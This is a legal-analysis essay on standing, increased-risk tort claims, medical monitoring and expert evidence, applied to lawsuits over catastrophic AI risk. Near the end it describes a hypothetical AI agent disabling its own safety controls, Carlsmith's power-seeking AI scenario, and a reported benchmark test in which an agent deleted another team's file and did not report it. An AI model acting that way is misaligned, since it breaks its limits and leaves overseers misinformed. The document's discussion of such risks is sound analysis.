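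Between the methyl bromide and tire pressure decisions, the Supreme Court considered a much larger danger, climate change, in *Massachusetts v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2007). Nineteen private organizations had asked the EPA in 1999 to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The agency refused in 2003, and Massachusetts joined other states, cities and environmental groups in challenging the refusal. Five of the nine justices held that Massachusetts had standing. One plaintiff with standing was enough, so they did not need to examine the others.

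The state owned much of the coastal land at risk. The EPA did not contest statements that global sea levels had risen 10 to 20 centimeters during the 20th century and that the water had begun to cover the coast. Repairs alone could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for the majority that the risk of catastrophic harm, "though remote, is nevertheless real". That sentence is useful to anyone who wants a court to take an unlikely disaster seriously, but the state's standing did not depend on the disaster, because the state was already losing land.

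The EPA also argued that a lawsuit about American cars could not fix climate change, since growing emissions from China and India would probably cancel out any reduction. The majority answered that governments rarely solve a huge problem in one step, and that lower emissions from American cars would slow the growth in global emissions whatever other countries did. Under this reasoning, an order can satisfy redressability by making a danger somewhat smaller.

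Two features of the case made the test easier to pass. Massachusetts is a state, and on joining the Union it gave up powers it could otherwise have used to protect itself, such as negotiating a climate treaty. The majority said this entitled the state to "special solicitude". Congress had also given people a right to challenge the EPA's refusals in court, and someone with such a right can sue "without meeting all the normal standards for redressability and immediacy". The majority did not say whether either feature would have been enough alone. Later judges can therefore easily distinguish the case, as one did in *Hunt v. OpenAI*.

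Chief Justice John Roberts wrote a dissent on standing, joined by three other justices. He found no basis in earlier cases for making standing easier for states, and he took the special treatment as a sign that Massachusetts could not pass the ordinary test. He thought the state's prediction of how much land it would lose by 2100 was conjecture built on a series of estimates, and that accepting such a distant date would make the imminence requirement "utterly toothless". New American cars produced only a fraction of 4% of the world's greenhouse gases, so he doubted that regulating them would save any particular piece of coast. He believed Congress and the president should handle the problem. Critics writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, complained that states could now sue on "the thinnest of allegations of harm".

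Roberts's objection to partial redress does not seem decisive to me. Every individual source of greenhouse gases is a small share of the total, so if smallness were enough to defeat a claim, nobody could challenge a failure to regulate any of them. His point about compounded estimates is stronger, and the Court later gave it more weight in *Clapper*. A *Harvard Law Review* commentary named *Massachusetts* among the cases that could not have met *Clapper*'s standard. *Standing Still* (Chin, 2015) argued instead that environmental plaintiffs had little to fear, partly because footnote 5 of *Clapper* preserved the "substantial risk" test.

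### The youth climate suits of 2026

Two recent Ninth Circuit decisions show how hard it is for private plaintiffs to repeat what Massachusetts did. In *G.B. v. EPA*, 18 young people challenged the government's use of discounting, in which officials give less weight to benefits that arrive later. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $1 million of avoided damage 50 years from now counts as about $228,000 today. The plaintiffs said discounting discriminated against children and led the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases too weakly.

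The Ninth Circuit ruled against the young plaintiffs in April 2026 on all three elements of standing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Youth Lose Appeal Over EPA's Emissions 'Discounting' Rule* (2026). The law professor Jonathan Adler noted in *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Kids Climate Case Against Discounting in Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2026) that the court did not decide whether discounting is lawful. The court also did not deny that climate change harms children.

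In June 2026, the Ninth Circuit rejected a suit by 22 children and young adults against three of President Trump's executive orders promoting energy production, including coal, in *Lighthiser v. Trump*. The suit failed on causation and redressability, and the judges did not reach injury. They thought the plaintiffs could only speculate that the orders would cause the many agency decisions the plaintiffs feared. Agencies weigh many factors and might make the same decisions under other laws, so blocking the orders might change nothing. The judges cited *Clapper*, where the government could also have used other powers to carry out surveillance.

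The remedy was also a problem, because the plaintiffs wanted an injunction against everything agencies did to carry out the orders, which would have covered hundreds of present and future actions. A judge would have had to decide whether officials were secretly relying on a forbidden order each time they made a new energy policy. The trial judge had predicted hearings "until the expiration of [their] collective lifetimes". The decision is not binding precedent, but it closely followed the reasoning of *G.B.*

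### A number, a mechanism and a statute

NRDC and Massachusetts each challenged a specific EPA decision under the Clean Air Act, had figures that their opponents accepted or left unchallenged, and could point to a physical process leading from emissions to harm. Public Citizen also challenged a specific decision and had a plausible mechanism, since underinflated tires overheat and fail, but it lost because of its figures. The young plaintiffs could draw on the same climate science as Massachusetts, but they lost largely because they attacked broad policies whose effects depended on many later decisions. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's commentary, *Ninth Circuit Rejects Youth Challenge to Federal Regulatory Accounting Policies*, predicts that future climate plaintiffs will target particular regulations instead.

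Congress could make it easier to sue over other dangers. If it required an agency to limit a risk from AI and let people sue when the agency refused, a plaintiff could challenge a specific decision and might face a looser test of immediacy and redressability. She would still need a concrete injury of her own, and a statute cannot provide evidence of one, such as the measurements of sea level rise that Massachusetts had.

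## Contaminated water and asbestos: suing over an increased risk of disease

People who have swallowed or breathed a poison can often show a direct link between the defendant's conduct and themselves, which the young climate plaintiffs could not. But they are not ill and may never be. Most sue under state tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause, so judges have to decide whether a higher chance of cancer is a harm.

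### The wells of Jackson Township

In 1972, Jackson Township in New Jersey opened a landfill in an area called Legler. The state's permit excluded liquid industrial waste and limited how deep the township could bury anything. The township disregarded these conditions, and twelve chemicals, including benzene and chloroform, leached into the aquifer that supplied nearby wells. Four of the twelve were known carcinogens. By November 1978, when the health board told residents not to drink the water, some had been drinking it for up to six years. Residents then spent 20 months without running water, and the township delivered water on request in 40-gallon barrels that each weighed more than 100 pounds.

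In *Ayers v. Township of Jackson*, 339 residents sued, none of them for an existing illness. The jury awarded about $15.9 million. Both sides appealed, and in May 1987 the Supreme Court of New Jersey reached a different result on each part of the claim.

| Claim | Jury's award | Result in the highest court |
|---|---|---|
| 20 months without running water | $5,396,940 | Upheld |
| Distress at having drunk the water | $2,056,480 | Refused |
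| Yearly medical examinations | $8,204,500 | Allowed |
| Increased risk of disease | None (the trial judge had dismissed it) | Refused |

The award for emotional distress failed because a New Jersey statute protects public bodies from most claims for pain and suffering. A private company would not have had that defense.

The increased-risk claim failed because the residents could not quantify the risk. Their toxicologist, Joseph Highland, testified that the water had raised their risk of cancer, but he could not estimate by how much because nobody knew how the chemicals acted in combination. For at least six of the chemicals, there were no data on cancer. The majority accepted that an increased risk from significant exposure is "clearly an 'injury'" under the statute. But it thought that jurors without a figure would have no guide to how much to award, and that courts would face vast numbers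 of claims over diseases that might never appear. It also noted that the legislature had wanted judges to be cautious about new kinds of claims against public bodies.

One judge dissented on this point, observing that courts compensate people for damaged reputations and invasions of privacy, which are also hard to measure. The majority replied that those wrongs have already happened by the time of trial, whereas the cancer has not. But the majority had just agreed that the risk was itself an injury, which weakens this reply. The residents already faced that risk, although nobody could say how large it was.

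The claim for the cost of medical examinations did not depend on that figure. The majority borrowed an example from a case about a plane crash. A motorcyclist runs a red light and knocks down a man, who lands on his head. Doctors recommend tests, which find nothing wrong. The motorcyclist should still pay for the tests, because his carelessness made them necessary. For the Legler residents, a physician had listed the examinations they needed and the cost of each. The award was about $24,200 per person.

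Under the court's rule, experts must show that monitoring is reasonable and necessary given how much exposure there was, how toxic the chemicals are, how serious the possible diseases are, how much the exposure has raised the risk, and how much early diagnosis would help. A resident whose chance of cancer was "only slightly higher than the national average" might still qualify. The seriousness of the disease counts here, as it does when a doctor decides whether to order a scan, though seriousness hardly counts in the tests for standing.

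### The snowmen of Grand Central

Michael Buckley, the pipefitter who breathed asbestos dust, worked in the steam tunnels under Grand Central Terminal. He and his colleagues hammered and sliced insulation off hot pipes without protective gear, and came out so white with dust that people called them the snowmen of Grand Central. Buckley's suit was a test case for as many as 140 other workers. They sued under a federal statute that lets railroad workers recover for injuries caused by an employer's negligence.

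All nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Buckley's claim for fear of cancer. Two did so because he had no medical evidence of severe distress. The other seven held, as a general rule, that contact with a substance that may cause disease much later is not the kind of "physical impact" that entitles a healthy worker to damages for distress. They doubted that a jury could tell whether someone's strong reaction to a rise in the risk of dying from, say, 23% to 28% was genuine. Buckley had kept smoking and working with insulation, although he could have transferred to another job.

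The ruling on checkups was narrower. The majority refused to let Buckley collect a lump sum, and noted that even state courts that favored such claims had been uneasy about lump sums. In *Ayers*, the judges had let the residents keep theirs but recommended that future courts set up a supervised fund that would pay only for tests people actually had. The *Buckley* majority did not decide whether railroad workers could get a more limited remedy like this.

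It also found it hard to separate the cost of *extra* tests from the cost of routine ones. One of Buckley's experts conceded that the American Cancer Society already recommended screening for colon cancer, and would not rule out that chest X-rays benefit smokers never exposed to asbestos. Federal safety rules already required many employers to pay for checkups, so a court might award money for tests that an employer would have paid for anyway.

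Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, joined by Justice John Paul Stevens, would have let the monitoring claim proceed. She relied on a test from the Third Circuit, under which a plaintiff must prove four things with expert evidence:

1. The defendant's negligence significantly exposed her to a proven hazardous substance.
2. The exposure significantly increased her risk of a serious disease that takes time to appear.
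3. A reasonable doctor would therefore prescribe different checkups from those an unexposed person needs.
4. Tests exist that make early detection and treatment possible and beneficial.

Ginsburg thought the majority's fear of a flood of lawsuits was "overblown". She argued that an employer could avoid the claim by offering the checkups itself, and that few of the millions who had touched a toxic substance could prove that an employer had negligently exposed them to it. The majority answered that people other than employees could use the same test to sue other defendants.

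### More likely than not

Buckley's experts put a number on his risk, but it did little to help him because many courts don't let a plaintiff recover for a future disease unless she will more likely than not develop it. *Ayers* describes the case of Hagerty, a barge worker who was drenched in a carcinogenic chemical because of an equipment defect. A federal appeals court refused him damages for the risk of cancer because he could not show that cancer was probable, though it allowed him to claim for his fear and the cost of his checkups. The same court let another man recover for cancer he did not yet have, because asbestos had already affected his health and his chance of developing cancer was above 50%.

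The alternative is proportional recovery, which multiplies the loss by its probability, as in the Connecticut jury instruction described earlier. For a cancer that would cause a loss of $1 million, the two rules give these results:

| Proven risk | More-likely-than-not rule | Proportional recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0 | $50,000 |
| 20% | $0 | $200,000 |
| 49% | $0 | $490,000 |
| 51% | $1,000,000 | $510,000 |

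Suppose a factory exposes 1,000 people to a 20% risk of disease each. About 200 of them will fall ill, at a total cost of $200 million. If everyone sues while healthy, the factory pays nothing under the first rule and $200 million under the second, proportional recovery. If the risk is 51%, the factory pays $1 billion under the first rule for about $510 million of harm. Proportional recovery therefore gives companies a much better guide to how much to spend on safety.

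Judges have a fair objection to compensating people in proportion to their risk. A federal court in Massachusetts, ruling on polluted wells in the town of Woburn, reasoned that this gives too little to people who develop cancer and a "windfall" to everyone else. In the factory example, the 800 people who stay healthy keep $200,000 each, while the 200 who fall ill receive a fifth of what they lost.

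Courts usually make people wait until they fall ill before suing over the disease. In *Ayers*, the New Jersey judges confirmed that neither the filing deadline nor the earlier lawsuit would stop Legler residents who fell ill from suing again. But waiting can leave people unable to prove what caused their illness. If an exposure raises the risk of fatal cancer from 23% to 28%, it accounts for 5 of every 28 fatal cancers among those exposed, or about 18%. A worker who relies only on those rates cannot show that the exposure probably caused his cancer. The *Ayers* majority admitted that some residents might get no compensation for this reason, and asked the legislature to address the problem.

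### When a doctor costs a patient her chance

The main exception to the more-likely-than-not rule is the loss-of-chance claim in medicine. In *Herskovits v. Group Health Cooperative* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer had cut a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%, and he died. Under that rule his family would lose, because he would probably have died even with a prompt diagnosis. Washington State's highest court let the claim go to a jury. Courts that accept such claims often treat the lost chance as the injury and award damages in proportion to it. If full damages for the death would be $1 million, the family would receive $140,000 for the lost 14 percentage points.

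In most of these cases the patient has already died or become sicker, so the uncertainty is about what caused a past event. New Jersey's judges kept to that limit in an earlier case about a doctor who missed a breast cancer. The cancer had already recurred, and they let the patient try to prove that the delay in diagnosis had increased her risk and helped bring the disease back. They declined to decide whether the increased risk alone would have been enough. *Dillon*, the Illinois catheter case, goes further, because the patient recovered damages for complications that had not happened.

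Medicine suits this approach for practical reasons. Patients go to doctors to protect their chances, and hospitals have survival figures for thousands of earlier patients at each stage of a disease. There are no comparable figures for someone who drank twelve chemicals at once.

### Where the states stand on monitoring

State courts still disagree about whether people with no present illness can recover the cost of medical monitoring. When the Supreme Court decided *Buckley* in 1997, it cited decisions allowing such recovery from the highest courts of New Jersey, Utah and California and from an appeals court in Arizona. In the California case, *Potter*, the court refused damages for fear of an improbable cancer but allowed plaintiffs to recover the cost of tests to detect it.

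More recent decisions have mostly gone the other way. In *Brown v. Saint-Gobain Performance Plastics Corporation* (2023), residents of the Merrimack area alleged that a factory had contaminated their drinking water with PFOA, an industrial chemical that they linked to kidney and testicular cancer. The Supreme Court of New Hampshire held that an increased risk is not an injury. Quoting a 1941 decision, the judges said it would be "absurd" if twenty people endangered by a careless act could all sue at once and then lost their claims when the danger passed.

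The falling-beam example fits badly because the twenty people who escape the beam know at once that they are safe, whereas people who have drunk PFOA may need years of tests to find out. The motorcycle example is closer to their situation. But the New Hampshire judges also argued that the cost of a test is *damages*, which a plaintiff can claim only after she has shown an injury. The two states' main disagreement is whether an unwanted need for medical tests is a harm in itself, as New Jersey holds, or only an expense that may result from a harm, as New Hampshire does.

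The New Hampshire judges also relied on the governor's veto of a 2020 bill that would have allowed monitoring claims without present injury. They took the veto as the state's current policy. The veto is odd evidence of a public consensus, since the legislature had passed the bill, but the bill's passage does show that the change could come through legislation.

Inside Class Actions' *New Hampshire Supreme Court Rejects Medical Monitoring Claims* (2023) lists seven other states that reject such claims. New York is one, although the judges in *Ayers* had cited a New York appeals court to support their ruling. According to Legal Newsline's *New York's high court rejects independent cause of action for medical monitoring*, people there can still recover the cost of monitoring if they have a physical injury. Illinois is another, because of the ruling on Chicago's water mains. The Washington Legal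 Foundation (2023), which files briefs supporting business, quotes the Illinois judges as saying that a physical-injury rule gives juries a "workable standard".

In *Smith v. Terumo BCT* (October 2025), the Colorado Court of Appeals ruled against a man who sued over chemical emissions from a factory. He argued that his body had absorbed the chemical, but the court required some change in the body's structure or function. It held that an increased risk alone did not even give him standing under state law. A federal judge had predicted in 1991 that Colorado would probably allow such claims. The law firm Dechert (2025), which defended the factory's owner in the New Hampshire case, describes *Smith* as part of "a growing contingent" of similar rulings.

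A September 2024 fire at a Georgia chemical plant led to an evacuation order for more than 17,000 people, some of whom want the company to fund a medical monitoring program. Alston & Bird's *Georgia Supreme Court Leaves Medical Monitoring Question Open* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the state's highest court declined to say whether Georgia law allows this. The court told the federal trial judge to determine first whether the plaintiffs had alleged a legal injury, which could be an invasion of their property or, at this early stage, a harm that is "imminent and substantial".

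| Monitoring without present illness | States |
|---|---|
| Allowed | Arizona (appeals court), California, New Jersey, Utah |
| Refused | Alabama, Colorado (appeals court), Illinois, Kentucky, Michigan, Mississippi, New Hampshire, New York, Oregon |
| Undecided | Georgia |

The table covers only the states that these sources name, and the rulings in the first row are all more than thirty years old.

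### From chemicals to AI

A person who fears a catastrophe from AI would have trouble with every part of the test Ginsburg favored. The Legler residents could point to water they had drunk. The danger of losing control of advanced AI involves no similar physical exposure, and much of it comes from systems that companies have yet to build. If living in a world with such companies counted as exposure, everyone would have a claim, which would mean far more claims than the majority feared in *Buckley*. The test also compares the plaintiff's needs with those of an unexposed person, and no such person would exist. Whether advanced AI is a "proven" hazard is also disputed.

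Monitoring would also work differently for AI. A doctor checks for cancer by examining the plaintiff, but checking for signs of an AI catastrophe would require examining the AI, for example by testing whether it deceives its supervisors. The developer controls the AI, so money for the plaintiff's own checkups would not help her. She would need a court order forcing the developer to run the tests or let someone else run them, and the court would probably ask her to show an imminent injury first.

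A more modest claim could succeed. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, and the hospital hires specialists who check whether it altered any patient records and find that it didn't. The hospital closely resembles the man knocked down by the motorcycle, and a court that followed *Ayers* might well make a careless developer pay for the specialists. However, the award would cover the response to a break-in that had already happened and would not reflect any risk to humanity.

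Damages for the catastrophe itself would be either zero or impossible to pay. Under the more-likely-than-not rule, plaintiffs would recover nothing for the invented 4% risk used earlier. Under proportional recovery, the expected loss of $400,000 a person would total $132 trillion for 330 million Americans. At the skeptical estimate of 0.16%, the total would still be about $5.3 trillion. No company could pay such sums in advance, and after an extinction nobody would be left to pay or collect. A developer that expects to pay only for accidents it can afford therefore has too little financial reason to prevent the worst ones.

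### Weil's proposal for punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a way around this. He argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate, so courts should make developers pay for the risk before such a disaster happens. They would do this through punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. If an AI system caused a smaller accident that showed its developer had also risked an uninsurable disaster, the developer would pay for both the accident and the risk.

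Suppose an AI agent disables its own safety controls to finish a task and causes $1 million of damage. Experts estimate that releasing a system with that flaw carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss is $100 million, and under a simple version of the proposal the court would add that to the $1 million. (If several accidents revealed the same risk, courts would have to divide the $100 million among them, or the developer would pay it more than once.) The plaintiff already has an injury, so neither *TransUnion* nor New Hampshire's rule would bar her claim.

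Existing law would have to change. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil identifies two obstacles: plaintiffs must prove negligence, and courts can award punitive damages only in limited circumstances. He would replace negligence with strict liability, under which a defendant pays even if it took reasonable care. The law already applies this rule to abnormally dangerous activities, and Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. By February 2026, his plan also included insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities (Harvard College, 2026).

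One objection is that a developer could train its systems to avoid the small, visible failures that lead to lawsuits, which would remove the warning signs while the larger danger remained. Weil accepts that this could happen, and proposes awarding punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the accident would also reduce the uninsurable risk. A maker would owe no extra damages for a delivery robot that misjudges a curb, because better curb detection does nothing to prevent a catastrophe, but might owe a great deal for an agent that switches off its controls. This improves the incentive, but a court would have to decide how much a particular safety measure would reduce a danger that has never materialized.

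Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think tort law can do only so much about frontier AI and should mainly fill gaps until regulation arrives. Weil (2024) disagrees in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that liability deals directly with the core problem. Caution about tort law seems justified on at least one point. A lawsuit needs an accident, and if the first serious failure leaves nobody able to sue, courts will never have had a case in which to award damages.

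Weil reports that most of his critics doubt either that AI poses a catastrophic risk or that his plan is politically realistic. The plan faces difficulties even if both are accepted. Under *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Constitution will seldom permit punitive damages of ten or more times the compensatory damages, and the ratio in the example above is 100 to 1. The amount also depends on the experts' probability estimates. If the developer's expert puts the chance of catastrophe 25 times lower, the extra damages fall from $100 million to $4 million. The Legler residents' toxicologist at least had laboratory data on some of the chemicals, but the residents lost their increased-risk claim because he could not quantify the risk for the jury.

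## General Electric v. Joiner: when expert testimony about risk is admitted

The toxicologist in *Ayers* testified even though he could not say how much the water had raised the residents' risk of cancer. A federal judge today might not let him. For much of the 20th century, federal judges generally admitted scientific testimony only if the expert's field accepted the method behind it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc.* (1993) replaced that test. Two boys with serious birth defects had sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug that their mothers had taken. The Court told trial judges to decide for themselves whether an expert's method is reliable, and suggested several things to consider:

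- whether anyone can test the theory, and whether anyone has
- whether other scientists have reviewed and published it
- how often the method gives wrong answers
- whether there are standards for using it
- whether scientists in the field generally accept it

Judges do not have to apply every factor, and an expert who fails one can still testify. The testimony must also fit the case, so a sound study of a different question is not enough.

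### The electrician and the infant mice

Robert Joiner became an electrician for the city of Thomasville, Georgia, in 1973. To repair transformers, he often had to put his hands and arms into their oily cooling fluid, which sometimes splashed into his eyes and mouth. In 1983 the city discovered that some of the fluid contained PCBs, hazardous chemicals that Congress had largely banned five years earlier. Joiner learned in 1991 that he had small-cell lung cancer. He sued Monsanto, which had made PCBs, and General Electric and Westinghouse, which had made transformers and fluid.

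Joiner had smoked for about eight years, and both his parents had smoked. He claimed that PCBs had "promoted" his cancer, not that they were its only cause, and that without them it would have appeared many years later or never. The trial judge excluded his experts and ended the case. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the exclusion in *General Electric Co. v. Joiner* (1997).

The experts relied partly on studies in which infant mice developed tumors after researchers injected massive doses of PCBs into their stomachs or abdomens. Joiner was an adult, the fluid he touched generally contained no more than 500 parts per million of PCBs, and he had a different kind of cancer from the mice. No study had found that PCBs caused cancer in adult mice or, as one expert admitted, in any other species. Joiner's lawyers did not explain why the results applied to him. They argued about whether animal studies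 can ever support an expert's opinion, which was not in dispute.

The experts also cited four studies of people:

| People studied | Lung cancer deaths | Weakness as evidence for Joiner |
|---|---|---|
| Workers exposed to PCBs at an Italian capacitor plant | Above expectations | The researchers saw no grounds for blaming exposure at the plant |
| Workers at Monsanto's PCB plant in Illinois | Somewhat above expectations | The increase was not statistically significant, and the researchers suggested no link |
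| Norwegian cable workers exposed to mineral oil | Significantly higher | The study did not mention PCBs |
| People in Japan exposed to PCBs | Significantly higher | They had also swallowed toxic rice oil and met other possible carcinogens |

Joiner argued that under *Daubert*, judges should examine only an expert's methods, not the expert's conclusions. Chief Justice William Rehnquist replied for the majority that "conclusions and methodology are not entirely distinct from one another". He wrote that experts often extrapolate from data, but a judge need not admit an opinion when only the expert's word connects it to the data. The judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

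All nine justices agreed that the appeals court was wrong to review the judge's decision especially strictly because she had excluded evidence. Appeals courts must defer to the trial judge whether she admits an expert or excludes one. The Court did not hold that the judge had to exclude Joiner's experts. Another judge might have let them testify, and an appeals court might have upheld that decision too.

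### Weighing the studies together

Justice John Paul Stevens agreed that each study was unpersuasive by itself, but the experts had considered the work of at least 13 researchers together with reports from the World Health Organization, Joiner's medical records and interviews with him. The trial judge had discussed six of the studies, one at a time. Stevens noted that the EPA also assesses cancer risks by weighing all the evidence, and that the companies' own experts had done the same. His example of real junk science was a phrenologist using the shape of a man's skull to predict that he will be dangerous.

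Statistics support Stevens on one point, since results that are not significant separately can be significant when combined. Suppose two factories each record 15 lung cancer deaths when 10 would be normal. At either factory, chance alone would produce at least 15 deaths about 8% of the time, so neither result meets the usual 5% standard for statistical significance. Together the factories have 30 deaths when 20 would be normal, and chance alone would produce at least 30 only about 2% of the time.

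Combining studies reduces the role of chance, but a study of mineral oil still doesn't measure the effects of PCBs. Stevens's argument is therefore stronger for the Italian and Monsanto studies, which he singled out, than for the other two. He also thought the majority had blurred *Daubert*'s distinction between methods and conclusions. He seems right, because a judge who looks for an analytical gap has to form some view of what the data support.

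### Why some courts ask for a doubled risk

Even a good study of a whole population may not show what made one person ill. Suppose a chemical raises the rate of a disease from 10 cases per 100,000 people to 20. Half the cases among exposed people are due to the chemical, so there is a 50% chance that it caused any one exposed patient's disease. If *R* is the exposed group's rate divided by the normal rate, the share of cases due to the exposure is (*R* − 1)/*R*. When *R* is 3, the share is 67%. In the earlier asbestos example, *R* is only about 1.2 (28/23), which gives the 18% share.

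Some courts therefore require evidence that the exposure more than doubled the risk, since only then is it more likely than not to have caused the plaintiff's disease. The Ninth Circuit required such evidence in 1995, after the Supreme Court sent *Daubert* back. None of the families' experts on population studies claimed that Bendectin more than doubled the risk of birth defects, and the families lost.

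The rule can be unfair to some plaintiffs. If a chemical brings on illness earlier in people who would have become ill anyway, comparing total cases will miss the harm. Part of Joiner's claim was that this had happened to him. The rule can also be unfair when a doctor is able to rule out other causes. Suppose a chemical adds 50 cases to a normal 100, so it causes a third of the total. If smoking causes 60 of the normal 100 and the patient never smoked, only 40 normal cases remain to compare with the 50 extra ones. The chance that the chemical caused the patient's illness rises to about 56%, assuming it affects smokers and nonsmokers equally. Joiner could not have used this argument because he had smoked.

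### Rule 702 since December 2023

*Daubert* and *Joiner* interpreted Rule 702, which the federal judiciary rewrote in 2000 and amended again on December 1, 2023. The side that offers a qualified expert must now show the judge that each of these is more likely than not true:

1. Her specialized knowledge will help the jury understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact.
2. She has based her testimony on enough facts or data.
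3. She has used reliable principles and methods.
4. Her opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those methods to the facts of the case.

Carlton Fields' *Amendments to Federal Rule of Evidence 702 Take Effect in December 2023* identifies two changes: the explicit burden of proof and the new wording of the fourth condition. The old wording concerned whether the expert had applied her methods reliably, while the new wording focuses on the opinion itself. According to Reed Smith's *Ninth Circuit Gets on Board with the Rule 702 Amendments*, the purpose was to keep each opinion within what the expert's evidence and methods can reliably support. This resembles *Joiner*'s concern about the analytical gap between data and opinion.

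*The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Capra, 2024), an account from inside the drafting committee, describes the six years it took to change these few words. Many judges had treated weak data or a misapplied method as a question of "weight", meaning that the jury should hear the expert and decide how much to believe her. Under the amended rule, the judge must be satisfied with the data and the method before the jury hears the expert. But Trial Magazine (2025), written for plaintiffs' lawyers, notes that little of the text changed, and judges at first disagreed about how much difference it made. The Washington Legal Foundation (2025) contrasts two rulings from 2024. One federal judge in Illinois thought earlier decisions on the subject should be disregarded, while another judge continued to "favor admission over exclusion" because his appeals court had long done so.

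The Ninth Circuit took the strict view in *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025). Peter Engilis blamed the weedkiller Roundup for his blood cancer. His expert used an accepted technique in which a doctor lists the possible causes of a disease and rules them out one by one, but he did not reliably rule out obesity. The court upheld the expert's exclusion and said there is "no presumption in favor of admission". The IADC, an association of defense lawyers, reports that many appeals courts now require proof of each condition in the rule.

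The Fourth Circuit was more lenient in *Sommerville v. Union Carbide*, a case about the industrial gas ethylene oxide. According to Law360's *Mealey's Daubert* (2026), the companies called the Fourth Circuit's standard "toothless" and asked the Supreme Court to review it. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), in a supporting brief, framed the question as whether objections to the facts an expert relies on always go to the jury. On May 26, 2026, the Court declined to hear the case, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Sommerville v. Union Carbide Corp.* (2026). That left the Fourth Circuit's ruling in place but did not endorse it.

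The Second Circuit has also revived testimony that a trial judge had excluded. In *Rutledge v. Walgreen* (2026), families claimed that the painkiller acetaminophen causes autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The trial judge had accused one of their experts of cherry-picking studies. Lowenstein Sandler's *Rutledge v. Walgreen* quotes the appeals court as saying that an expert may prefer one study to another if he has a "coherent, scientifically plausible reason". His analysis was admissible even if a jury might find it unconvincing. In *Second Circuit Disappoints with Big Reversal*, Alexander (2026) objects that the court should have asked whether the experts applied their methods reliably, rather than whether the methods were generally accepted. Like most published criticism of lenient rulings, his comes from the defense side. Still, *Rutledge* is closer to Stevens's opinion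 in *Joiner* than to the majority's, so an expert on a disputed risk may have a better chance of being allowed to testify in New York than in California.

### Carlsmith's six steps

Suppose a plaintiff with standing wanted to stop a company from training a more powerful AI because the AI might cause human extinction. Even if the risk was small, she would have to show that her expert's method of estimating it was probably reliable.

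The expert might use a multi-step argument. The best-known one is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), in which the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith considered what might happen by 2070. He assigned each step a probability that assumes the earlier steps have occurred.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that makes and carries out plans | 65% |
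| People have strong incentives to build and use it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build versions that never seek power in unintended ways than versions that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do great damage, such as $1 trillion worth | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

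The product is about 5%. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% in 2022. Progress since then has made the first two steps look more likely, but even if both were certain, his other figures would give only about 10%. Most of the disagreement is about the third, fourth and fifth steps.

The argument does reasonably well on peer review, because Carlsmith's employer, the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, published critical reviews of it. It does poorly on general acceptance, because the reviewers' own estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 75%. It has no known error rate, and people who accept the same six steps have no agreed standard for choosing the same numbers. Carlsmith described his own numbers as rough and subjective. A company's lawyer would ask what data led him to double his estimate in about a year. He could truthfully answer that he had thought about it more,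 but in *Joiner*'s terms, only his word would connect the data to the figure.

A judge might still let an expert explain how such a catastrophe could happen and which assumptions it requires. Judges can admit part of an expert's testimony and exclude the rest, as one did in 2026 when she limited what the computer scientist Stuart Russell could say. A probability is harder to admit than an explanation. Carlsmith's 5% also has a problem of fit. Even if it were reliable, it would not be the chance of extinction, because his last step includes futures in which people survive without power.

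### What a survey of researchers can prove

The expert could instead report what AI researchers think. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. The median respondent saw a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power.

Courts often admit surveys when they need to establish what people believe, for example whether shoppers in a trademark case confuse two brands. A survey of AI researchers could likewise prove that many of them take the danger seriously, which might help show that a developer had been warned.

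The survey is much weaker evidence of the danger itself. About 15% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues contacted responded, and people who worry about AI may have been more or less likely than others to do so. When the question specified a catastrophe caused by human inability to control AI, the median answer rose to 10%, even though a narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it. Different groups answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves, but the method gave inconsistent results. The respondents know how to build AI, but that is different from having a record of accurate forecasts about it.

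### From cheating on tests to human extinction

Experiments on current models fit the *Daubert* factors best. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan classifies the results under "loss of control". In one test, an agent that was supposed to free up storage space deleted a file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

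*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gray Swan repeated each variant of its test five times, and the margins of error it calculated are wide. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the estimate is 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%.

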